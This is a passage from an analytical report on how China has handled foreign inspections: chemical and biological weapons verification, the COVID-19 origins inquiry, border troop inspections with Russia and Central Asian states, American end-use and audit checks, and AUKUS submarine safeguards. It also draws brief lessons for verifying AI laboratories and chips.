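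Under the convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can request a challenge inspection. No member has ever requested one, so China's willingness to accept one is untested. The United States has not made a request, although it has published its suspicions about China for years. It may fear a retaliatory request, particularly because it has exempted itself by law from part of the inspection rules. It may also expect that an inspection would find nothing conclusive.

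If the United States asked to inspect a military medical institute in Beijing, China would probably fail to gather the 31 votes needed to block the inspection, and the team would get in after at most a few days' delay. Managed access would then let China limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the three schedules. The tests would detect saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, but not fentanyl or its relatives, which are on none of the schedules, even if the laboratory had been turning them into weapons. To find evidence of that work, the inspectors would have to rely on documents, equipment and interviews. AI inspectors restricted to a fixed list of tests would similarly miss dangers that those tests don't cover.

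## What does China want from biological weapons verification, and how has it handled outside investigators?

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no inspectors. China joined in November 1984, and for more than twenty years it has asked the other members to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would create a verification system. But when negotiators had a complete draft in 2001, China objected to several of its main inspection provisions, and it had not endorsed the text when the United States rejected it. In the later inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, foreign investigators had no legal right to enter China. China admitted them once, withheld much of the raw data and refused a second phase.

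### The yearly forms

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) that China has submitted the convention's information forms every year since 1989. The forms cover disease outbreaks, highest-containment laboratories, national laws, biodefence research, scientific publications and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the forms. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

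Each government decides whether to publish its forms, and the United States and many European countries do. China has shared its forms only with other member governments, so the public can't tell how complete they are. The US State Department claims that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has never declared it. China says it never had one. The forms include a section on past programmes, but they can't settle this disagreement because no one has the right to visit a site or see the records.

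### The draft protocol of 2001

The convention's members decided in 1994 to negotiate a verification protocol, after learning that some of them had run secret weapons programmes. Talks began in Geneva in January 1995. By February 2001 the negotiators had met for 59 weeks, according to *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (Rissanen, 2001). On 30 March their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a 210-page compromise.

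Under his draft, members would declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors from a new organisation would visit some declared sites, chosen at random. If a declaration left a question open, the governments concerned would first consult each other. A clarification visit could follow, but the host could normally refuse it unless the organisation's executive council ordered it. The most intrusive measure was an investigation, which could take inspectors to undeclared sites. The working draft of the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, required another member state to request an investigation, so the inspectorate could not start one on its own suspicion.

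At the spring session, China called the chairman's treatment of four subjects "one-sided": clarification visits, how the council would decide on investigations, the criteria for what members must declare, and trade (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*).

China preferred that visits take place only with the host country's consent. The title of a four-page paper it submitted in January 1999, *Clarification procedures and voluntary visit*, indicates this approach. But a country has less reason to fill in its declarations carefully if it can turn away anyone who comes to check them.

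In both the chemical weapons and test-ban talks, China had demanded that the council approve any investigation in advance, and it probably wanted the same rule for biological weapons. The rule matters more in biology than in the other fields because a laboratory can sterilise its equipment in hours, so each day of delay while the council votes helps a violator.

China also wanted members to declare past weapons programmes as far back as 17 June 1925, the date of the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. This would have covered Japan's biological attacks on China between 1937 and 1945. The chairman chose 1946 instead, and asked for only a general summary of most of the period from then until the convention took effect for each country. Either date would have required China to report the programme that the United States alleges, so China's proposal was not a way to avoid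 reporting it. China was more guarded about current activities. The CBW Conventions Bulletin, a specialist journal, named declared information as the subject on which China needed to compromise.

The dispute over trade was the most bitter. The convention forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it also promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. About thirty mostly Western countries, known as the Australia Group, coordinate their export controls on biological equipment, and many developing countries regarded this as a breach of the promise. In November 2000 Iran proposed that any country denied an export could appeal to a panel of experts, whose rulings would bind the supplier. China co-sponsored the proposal with seven other countries. Britain and seven allies replied that the convention creates no duty to sell and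 that no international body should be able to overturn a refusal. China was therefore seeking easier access to foreign biotechnology in return for inspection.

China's tactics also slowed the talks. With Iran and Pakistan, it insisted that negotiators keep working from the older "rolling text", which contained every country's proposals and about 1,400 passages in brackets, which marked disagreement. Negotiators had removed about three dozen brackets in the two-week February session. At that rate they would have needed about 78 more weeks, and they had seven. China may simply have wanted to protect positions that the chairman's draft had dropped, but a government eager to finish by November 2001, when the members were due to hold their five-yearly review conference, would hardly have chosen this method.

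The new Bush administration was reviewing its policy and barely spoke during the spring session. In *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, Brugger quotes an official in Geneva who thought China and others were reluctant to accept the draft as a basis for negotiation until they knew what the United States would do.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft "even with changes" and no longer wanted a binding protocol. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Owen James Sheaks, an assistant secretary of state, had made the technical case in June, arguing that countries would declare only a small fraction of the sites that could make weapons. He said a violator could hide illegal work inside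 a legitimate laboratory, clean up before inspectors arrived and, if that failed, use managed access to keep them from the evidence.

Much of this is true, and it applies to any inspection of biology, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Australia and Brazil answered that no treaty could be foolproof, and Australia added that the protocol would still make cheating harder. The United States also had a non-technical reason to object. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it was unwilling to open its own biodefence programmes to international scrutiny, and some of that work was of questionable legality.

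By then some fifty countries had endorsed the chairman's draft as the basis for finishing the talks. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) names Iran, Cuba and India, but not China, among those that had come to support it at the last session. China made no comment of its own on the American decision until the session's last day, 17 August, when its ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that "the position of one country" had made negotiations impossible. Some diplomats in Geneva thought China and Russia were unlikely to join a protocol without the United States. China never had to decide whether to accept the visits and investigations it had criticised.

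The members' attempts to save the process failed. The Acronym Institute reported that the United States made a new proposal less than two hours before that winter's review conference was due to end, and that the angry delegations adjourned for a year. When they met again in 2002, they agreed only to hold yearly meetings. They did not change the 1994 negotiating mandate, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that later decisions have not replaced it. Legally, the members could resume the old talks whenever they all agreed to.

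### China's calls for new talks

China has since presented itself as the protocol's defender. In September 2021 its ambassador in Geneva called for the next review conference to restart the negotiations and said the United States owed the world a clear explanation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021). Many developing countries also called for new negotiations that year, but the United States opposed them, and SIPRI noted a clear lack of consensus. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged "some countries" not to obstruct a protocol and backed Kazakhstan's idea of a specialised international body for biological safety.

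As a compromise, the December 2022 review conference set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures", with verification as one of seven topics. China argued in a paper submitted to the group that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance. The foreign ministry's summary of the paper does not mention any type of visit, notice period or voting rule.

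The members had encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. By the end of its ninth session, on 21 August 2026, delegations had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is not that close to agreeing on verification, because the draft's section on the subject mostly lists what a further group of experts might discuss, and delegates deliberately kept it general. Delegates were still arguing about sanctions that restrict trade in biotechnology, a new form of the old dispute over export controls. The mechanisms closest to agreement would review scientific developments and support international cooperation, but would not carry out inspections.

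The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". China could show more commitment to verification by helping to resolve the remaining disagreements in December than by repeating its call for a protocol.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or whether anyone would visit a laboratory. A month later China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the UN's disarmament committee that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides" on biological verification (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN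 Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). He did not mention Trump's idea, and he spoke of AI only in connection with chemical weapons, citing a training workshop that China and the OPCW had held in Shanghai.

This was a cautious answer to a vague offer. An AI system that searched publications, trade records and satellite images for suspicious patterns would resemble the foreign intelligence that China tried to exclude from the test-ban treaty, especially if the United States built it. China might more readily accept a system that an international body ran on data submitted by governments. Shen's phrase is consistent with either response.

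### Does China mean it?

There are reasons to think China's support for a verification protocol is sincere. It suffered biological attacks within living memory, and it already lets chemical weapons inspectors into civilian industrial sites under rules that bind all parties equally. It has also asked for a protocol consistently through several American administrations. Meier and Staack describe China as generally preferring binding agreements between governments to informal codes, and a biological protocol would be such an agreement.

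The same researchers add that China wants such agreements verified "with minimal invasiveness", which is consistent with its position in 2001. China also risks little by calling for a protocol. As long as the United States refuses one, China can demand it every year, earn the approval of developing countries and never have to show inspectors a military laboratory. The strongest evidence for this sceptical view comes from the spring of 2001, when a complete draft existed, the United States had not yet made its decision, and China was among the countries holding back.

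China could do several things now that would not depend on the United States. It could publish its yearly forms, and it could invite foreign experts to a biodefence laboratory, as France and Germany have done voluntarily. It could also say whether a clarification visit should be compulsory and how many votes an investigation should need. China has instead promoted the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for the conduct of scientists that laboratories may adopt if they wish. The Wuhan Institute of Virology also ran eight workshops on laboratory safety for developing countries between 2017 and 2024, which brought foreigners to the institute as trainees.

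China probably wants a protocol, but one that lets the host decline visits, requires other governments to approve investigations first, and reduces restrictions on trade. Its support for such a treaty could be sincere, but a rival would learn little from it about whether China would accept unwelcome inspectors.

### The COVID-19 inquiry

COVID-19 was first detected in Wuhan in December 2019. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals, perhaps at the city's Huanan market, or through an accident at one of its laboratories. The inquiry into the virus's origin brought foreign investigators to Chinese laboratories and hospitals with questions China found threatening, which the routine chemical inspections have not done. It was not an arms-control inspection, since few of those who suspected an accident believed the virus was a weapon.

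The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enter a country without its consent. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving it powers like those of weapons inspectors. China reacted angrily and soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. It attributed them to a trade investigation it had opened in 2018, but few in Australia believed the timing was a coincidence. In May 2020 China supported a milder resolution by the WHO's member states, which asked the organisation to look for the animal source of the Covid-19 virus.

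The terms gave China a large say. China and the WHO had to agree on who joined the international team. Chinese scientists would carry out the first phase of studies, and the international team would review the results and plan further work with them. Seventeen Chinese and seventeen international experts then wrote a joint report, which both groups had to accept.

The international members arrived on 14 January 2021, after a delay over permits. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly criticised the delay. They spent two of their four weeks in quarantine, working by video. They then visited hospitals, the closed market and, for about three and a half hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses.

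The main dispute was over raw data. The team asked for individual records of the 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019, and received summaries. Chinese researchers had also searched about 76,000 hospital records from the preceding two months for similar illnesses. They picked out 92 patients and found no antibodies in the 67 they could test. Some foreign members of the team thought the criteria too narrow and wanted a wider search, as well as tests on old samples at Wuhan's blood bank. Chinese legal rules delayed the use of those samples. Chinese scientists later tested tens of thousands of them and reported no infections. China therefore did some of the requested work, though no outsider took part in the testing.

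The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the same day that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the accident theory needed more investigation. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international members, later said that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. An arms-control inspectorate normally writes its own report and the inspected state can add comments, but in Wuhan China had a veto over the findings.

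In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan within a week, saying it showed arrogance towards science. China has maintained that further work should take place in other countries.

More Chinese data emerged by accident in early 2023, when Chinese scientists uploaded genetic sequences from swabs taken at the market three years earlier to an international database. Foreign researchers noticed them and found the DNA of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs that had also tested positive for it. The sequences disappeared from the database soon after the researchers contacted the Chinese team, which published its own analysis that spring. The data did not prove that the animals were infected, but they supported the explanation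 that the virus spread to people from animals at the market. China's government would seem to have less reason to fear that explanation than a laboratory leak. Because it was secretive even about data that supported an animal origin, its secrecy is not good evidence that a laboratory was responsible. Officials may have wanted to avoid blame for the wildlife trade, or to control anything published about the outbreak.

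The WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals as the source of COVID-19, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it needed. The missing material included hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group had not received other governments' intelligence reports either. In a white paper that April, the Chinese government had already said that it had shared its information, that a laboratory leak was extremely unlikely, and that the next stage of the search should be in the United States.

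An inquiry after a serious AI accident would probably face the same problem. Investigators would need the original logs more than a tour of the building, and the host would fear that the logs would show it was to blame.

### The demand to inspect American laboratories

The white paper repeated a demand that China had made since 2021. In August of that year, a month after China rejected audits in Wuhan, its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, asked the WHO to investigate the US army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina. Chinese officials pointed out that American regulators had halted work on dangerous germs at Fort Detrick in July 2019. The regulators did so because of failures in treating waste water, and no evidence connects either site with the pandemic. China has also made wider accusations about American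 military laboratories abroad.

Given its timing, the demand looks mainly like a reply to pressure. China did not offer to open the Wuhan laboratories if the Americans opened theirs, which would have been a more serious proposal and awkward for the United States to refuse. Such an exchange had happened in 1991, when American and British experts visited Soviet biological sites and, that December, a Soviet team toured American ones, including Fort Detrick. The visits did not end Western suspicions of the Soviet programme, but they took place without a protocol or an inspectorate because both sides had agreed to them.

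## Has China let rivals or neighbours inspect its forces or firms?

China has let foreign officers inspect some of its troops for about 25 years, but only near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian countries, whose troops it inspects in return. It has also let American officials check some of its companies, mostly when those companies would otherwise have lost access to American technology or investors. China negotiated these inspections directly with the governments that wanted access, without an international inspectorate. It has never agreed to let another country inspect its nuclear forces.

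### The border agreements

Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought on their border in 1969, and both countries kept large armies there for the next two decades. Their leaders agreed in May 1989 to reduce these forces, and negotiations began that November (Our China Story, 2025). *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990), a translated Soviet chart, compares the two positions. China proposed cuts to an equal depth on both sides of the border, within about 200 kilometres, and wanted them to cover military facilities too. The Soviet Union wanted to leave out facilities and let the depth depend on where the main forces were. China probably stood to gain more from an equal zone, because the Soviet Far East's main railway and many of its garrisons were close to the border, while China could keep most of its army further back.

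After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the talks as one side. The five countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 26 April 1996. Its text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996). Each side must tell the other every year how many troops and major weapons it keeps within 100 kilometres of the border, and neither may publish the figures. The agreement also limits exercises. On the western part of the border, for example, no exercise in the zone may involve more than 4,000 troops or 50 tanks.

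The 1996 agreement gives neither side a right to inspect the other. A side that doubts the other's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. If doubts remain, the side being questioned "may, at its own discretion" invite the other to visit the area.

A second agreement, which the same countries signed in Moscow on 24 April 1997, did create a right of inspection. RFE/RL reported that Jiang Zemin called it the first treaty in the Asia-Pacific region to reduce military forces. It allowed each side 130,400 ground, air and air-defence troops, 55,000 border guards and 3,900 tanks in the border zone. The cuts were modest. The Federation of American Scientists put the planned reduction in Russia's forces there at 15 per cent in its summary, *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*.

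*The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, on the Kazakh legal website zakonpravo.kz, reproduces the protocol to the Moscow agreement that set the inspection rules. The protocol divided the border into an eastern and a western section. Each side could inspect the other three times a year in each section during the cuts, and twice a year afterwards. The inspecting side had to give ten days' notice and name the sites it wanted to see. It could send up to seven people, who had 24 hours at each site and could bring cameras, binoculars and tape measures. The host could close off sensitive points, and Russia excluded the whole areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok from inspection.

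Inspectors could also ask to see places that were not on the list. They first had to request information, and the host had seven days to reply. If the reply did not settle the matter, they could choose an area of up to 16 square kilometres and visit it. China had therefore accepted something like a challenge inspection by a neighbour, though only in the border zone and with enough warning for the host to move out a unit as large as a tank regiment. There is no public account of such a visit.

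### How the border inspections have gone

A Chinese team carried out the first trial inspection on 11–16 October 1999, visiting army, air force and border-guard units in Russia's Primorye region. The two sides planned a trial in China early the next year and regular inspections after that, according to the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman (Rakhmanin 1999, *Transcript of Press Briefing by V. O. Rakhmanin*).

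China and four neighbouring countries had carried out more than 140 border disarmament inspections by November 2017, according to China Daily's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017), which relays a report in the Chinese army's newspaper. The protocol's allowance of two inspections a year in each direction, in each of two border sections, comes to eight a year, or 144 from 2000 to 2017. If the newspaper counted inspections as the protocol does, the two sides used nearly their whole allowance.

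The 1997 agreement was due to run until the end of 2020, but it renews for five years at a time unless a side objects, and the inspections have continued. In June 2025 the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said that they were on schedule and that troop numbers were below the limits (Central Asian Light, *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*, 2025). On 2–3 June 2026 a Chinese team visited several Russian units, including an air-defence missile unit (Shi, *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*).

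All these reports come from the participants, and the secrecy rule stops anyone else from checking the numbers. The limits have become easy to keep because Russia has sent much of its far-eastern army to Ukraine. The inspections have also never been tested by a serious quarrel between China and Russia. Even so, they contradict the common view that China's armed forces never admit foreign inspectors.

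China reached no such inspection arrangement with India. In November 1996 the two countries agreed to limit troops and weapons near their disputed border and to exchange data. They never set the limits, partly because they could not agree where the line between their forces ran, and their soldiers fought a deadly clash there in 2020. China and Russia, by contrast, had settled most of their border before they began inspecting each other's forces.

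### American scientists in Chinese weapons laboratories

China has also invited Americans to visit parts of its nuclear weapons complex. Danny Stillman, who ran a technical intelligence division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, began a series of visits in 1990. His hosts took him to laboratories that designed and tested weapons, and to the Lop Nur test site. They chose what he saw, and they may have wanted the United States to know how capable the Chinese programme was.

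In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) began more regular exchanges with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's warheads. The scientists worked on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify arms-control agreements, but they did not inspect each other's weapons. In July 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

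The exchanges ended because of American fears about espionage. In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information about American warheads, including the W88, a modern submarine-launched warhead. China denied it. American intelligence agencies agreed that espionage had probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but could not tell how much China had gained from spying and how much from published sources and its own research. No one has shown that the exchanges leaked secrets. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and China broke off its arms-control talks with the United States. Cooperation on protecting civilian nuclear material resumed in the 2000s.

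Exchange visits between AI laboratories would face the same difficulty. The access that lets each side check the other's work also gives it a chance to steal that work, and the side that believes it is ahead has more to lose.

### Why China refuses three-way nuclear limits

China said in 1982 that it would join disarmament talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. The United States has since cut its stockpile by more than 80 per cent, but China now sets a vaguer condition. Its November 2025 white paper, quoted in Rust (2025), *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, requires "comprehensive, verifiable and irreversible" cuts by the two largest nuclear powers before the others join them.

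In 2020 the Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear arms talks with Russia. China declined, and when American negotiators met the Russians in Vienna that June, they put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. In July Fu Cong, China's senior arms-control official, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, which he knew it would not do. In August 2025 China called a renewed American proposal for three-way talks neither reasonable nor realistic.

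Chinese and American officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, for the first time in nearly five years. The Americans suggested ways to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings, but got little response. In July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China evidently regarded the talks as a favour it could withdraw, since arms sales to Taiwan have no direct connection with nuclear accidents.

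New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States wants any successor to include China. China regretted the treaty's end but said that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Mokry (2026), in *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, finds nothing in the white paper about numerical limits or verification of nuclear forces, and no sign that China is open to talks between two or three countries.

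China's best argument against nuclear limits is that it has about 600 warheads, while the American stockpile has 3,748. Equal limits would allow China to build many more, and limits at present levels would make its inferiority permanent. Because its arsenal is small, China also relies on secrecy to help some of its missiles survive a first strike, and inspectors who learned where the missiles were would make this harder. This argument for secrecy has weakened as the arsenal has grown. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, cited by Rust, suggests that China may now feel secure enough to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

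So far China has accepted only openness that it controls. According to China's white paper, in extracts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), states should decide voluntarily what to disclose, and openness about intentions matters most. China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned some other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. These notices reduce the risk of a false alarm but don't show how many missiles China has.

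### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that counted warheads would need a way to confirm that an object presented as a warhead is one, without revealing its design. American, British and Russian laboratories have worked on "information barriers", electronic systems that measure the radiation from an object and show the inspector only a yes or no. Each side has to trust that the other has not hidden a back door in the electronics.

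The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* describes an alternative way to inspect warheads, published in April 2025 by researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, part of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. They simulated millions of nuclear components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with lead or low-enriched uranium in its place, and trained a neural network to tell them apart by the neutrons they emit. In an inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes would stand between the warhead and the detector. It would scramble the signal enough to hide the warhead's shape but still let through evidence that the material can sustain a chain reaction.

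The inspection would run over several randomised rounds, which makes cheating harder. If a fake had a chance p of passing one round, and the rounds were independent:

chance of passing n rounds = pⁿ

A fake with an even chance in each round would pass ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

The researchers propose that both sides write and train the software together and then seal it. This would reduce the risk of a back door but not remove it, because a flaw in a trained network can be hard to find. The network may also fail on a kind of fake that nobody simulated. The Star reports that the team has got past the first obstacle, training and testing, but still has to convince China's military leaders that the system won't leak secrets and persuade other countries to use it.

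The work builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed together more than a decade earlier, so interest in the problem has outlasted several bad periods in US-China relations. But it is a research paper, and the Chinese government has not offered to let anyone use the method on its warheads. Even a perfect test would show only that the inspected object was a warhead, not how many others China had.

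### Checking where American exports end up

The United States licenses exports of some advanced technology on condition that the buyer uses it as promised. Commerce Department officials visit some buyers before or after delivery to check. These visits are called end-use checks.

China was slow to accept American checks on exported goods. The two governments reached a first arrangement in June 1998, but according to the Cox committee, China did not consider itself bound to agree to a visit. A Chinese ministry would carry out any check, Americans could attend only by invitation, and China would allow no visit more than six months after a powerful computer had arrived. A new understanding in 2004 made checks more regular, though the Chinese Ministry of Commerce still arranged and accompanied them. From 2007 the United States let a few approved Chinese companies import certain goods without individual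 licences if they accepted on-site reviews.

By the early 2020s Chinese officials were often delaying the US Commerce Department's checks on Chinese buyers of American goods. On 7 October 2022 the department said that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days without a check, it could start moving the buyer to the Entity List, which can cut a company off from most American goods. The department also put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day.

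Under this pressure, the Chinese ministry soon began arranging checks. In December the department removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because it had verified them. It removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. After some refusals, the department moved several organisations to the Entity List.

Such a check shows only that a machine is in the right factory on the day of the visit, and the department has few officers abroad to visit thousands of buyers. Chips are also easy to move, which is one reason some American politicians want AI chips to report their own location, an idea China has attacked.

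### Opening the audit firms

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, to inspect every accounting firm that audits companies listed on American stock exchanges. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers to see whether they checked a company's accounts properly. For more than a decade China refused to allow this in full, saying the papers might contain state secrets. A law that took effect in March 2020 forbade foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China.

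Congress lost patience after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented sales. That December it passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from American markets if the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, could not inspect its auditor for three years running. In December 2021 the board found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. More than 250 Chinese companies were then listed in the United States, and many of them could have been barred from trading there in 2024.

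The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The board published its terms:

- It alone would choose which firms and which audits to inspect.
- It could see complete working papers, with a view-only procedure for some sensitive material such as personal data.
- It could interview the auditors and pass what it learned to the American stock-market regulator.

China's securities regulator described the same agreement differently, stressing that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be accurate, since the Americans got the papers they asked for and China could tell its public that it had kept control.

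More than 30 inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022, examining the work of KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. That December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding that Chinese authorities were preventing full inspections. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it reviewed and in three of the four by PwC. Later that year it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million. It continued its inspections in the following years.

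The threat worked because it was precise and had a deadline, and because China could remove some companies from the inspectors' reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two state-owned airlines followed in January 2023. Most of them gave the small volume of trading in their American shares as the reason, but leaving also meant that the board had no right to inspect future audits of several companies whose papers China was most likely to consider secret.

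### What the accepted cases share

China has accepted inspection when it received the same access in return or avoided a loss it could estimate. Chinese and Russian officers counted each other's tanks along the border. In the commercial cases, the Americans offered no access to their own companies, but Chinese firms would have lost money or technology if China had refused. The search of the Yinhe offered neither benefit, though it gave China a chance to prove the Americans wrong. Three-way nuclear limits also offer little that China wants, since the United States can't credibly threaten a specific penalty for refusing them.

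The host could also protect what it cared about most. The border inspectors stayed within 100 kilometres of the frontier and could not enter sensitive points, and most of China's nuclear missiles were outside that zone. Chinese officials arranged the end-use checks, and the state-owned companies left the New York Stock Exchange. Russia protected itself in the same way by exempting Khabarovsk and Vladivostok.

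The commercial cases are a poor guide to military ones. A company that wants foreign shareholders has a reason to open its books, and China's leaders can let it do so without endangering the state. The army has no comparable need for American approval. The border agreements are better evidence about the military, but they limited conventional forces that both sides already wanted to reduce.

Chinese AI companies fall between these cases. Many want foreign chips, customers or capital, so a foreign government could make access for inspectors a condition of sale, as the United States did with end-use checks. That leverage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips. A company that works for the army could also give up the foreign market, as PetroChina did, leaving China with no commercial reason to let inspectors in.

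## What inspections does China demand of other countries?

China has demanded stricter checks on Australia's planned nuclear submarines and on the water that Japan releases from the wrecked Fukushima power station. It has also called for investigations of American biological laboratories and closer monitoring of the chemical shells Japan left in China. By contrast, it voted against four resolutions on Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors in 2025 and 2026. China argues that one principle covers all these cases. It is fairly consistent about who should decide on inspections, but much less consistent about how strict they should be.

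### Fuel that inspectors can't reach

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership meant to give Australia at least eight nuclear-powered submarines. The boats will carry conventional weapons, but weapons-grade uranium will fuel their reactors. No country without nuclear weapons has operated nuclear-powered submarines before.

Safeguards depend on counting nuclear material, which is very difficult on a submarine because the vessel spends months at sea, its reactor is sealed, and its design is secret. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for a bomb. A tonne of uranium enriched to 93 per cent contains 930 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 37 bombs.

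Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country use nuclear material without safeguards for a military purpose that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid, such as propulsion. The country must first agree with the IAEA on when safeguards stop and resume, and must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The agency has no right to military secrets. No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

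Rauf (2022), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, called the exemption a loophole that the treaty's members should close. The danger in Australia's case looks small. The Canberra Times' *China, AUKUS clash over nuclear subs* reports that the fuel will arrive inside welded power units. To make a bomb, Australia would have to cut a reactor open and process the fuel in a plant it doesn't have. The precedent is more worrying because a country that enriches its own uranium could claim the same exemption and keep inspectors away from material that is much easier to divert. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

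### What China has asked the Board to do

In November 2021 the IAEA's Board added the submarine plan to its agenda. China's delegate proposed to the Board a special committee, open to every IAEA member, that would study the problem and report to the Board and the General Conference (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). He also asked the three governments to stop their cooperation, and the agency's staff not to negotiate with them, until the members agreed on a solution by consensus.

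China's legal case is set out in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023). The paper makes three main points:

- Nobody has used Article 14 before, and governments disagree about what it means, so the Board must interpret it. The agency's staff and the three partners have no authority to do so.
- The agency can't check fuel inside a naval reactor if it may learn only the total quantity and composition.
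- The IAEA's Statute forbids the agency to provide assistance that furthers a military purpose, and agreeing to the exemption would do that.

The second point is the strongest. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it is loaded and again decades later, but in between they would have to rely on seals and indirect evidence. The third goes too far, since it would prevent any country from using Article 14. For the first, the paper cites a 1978 letter in which the agency's director general told Australia that the Board had not interpreted the article because no country had asked to use it. The letter shows that the question was open in 1978, but not that only the Board may answer it.

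The AUKUS governments reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment, as long as the transfers are not for weapons and comply with safeguards. Speaking for all three governments in *Nuclear safeguards*, the British ambassador Kitsell (2025) said that the IAEA has long negotiated safeguards arrangements with individual members in confidence. China's information is similarly protected under its own safeguards agreement.

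The IAEA has largely gone along with the AUKUS governments on procedure. In March 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that Australia had asked to begin negotiations and said that an effective arrangement would be necessary. He has promised to send the result to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it. In September 2022 China had accused him of exceeding his authority in a report on the plan, according to the South China Morning Post's *China protests International Atomic Energy Agency over Aukus*.

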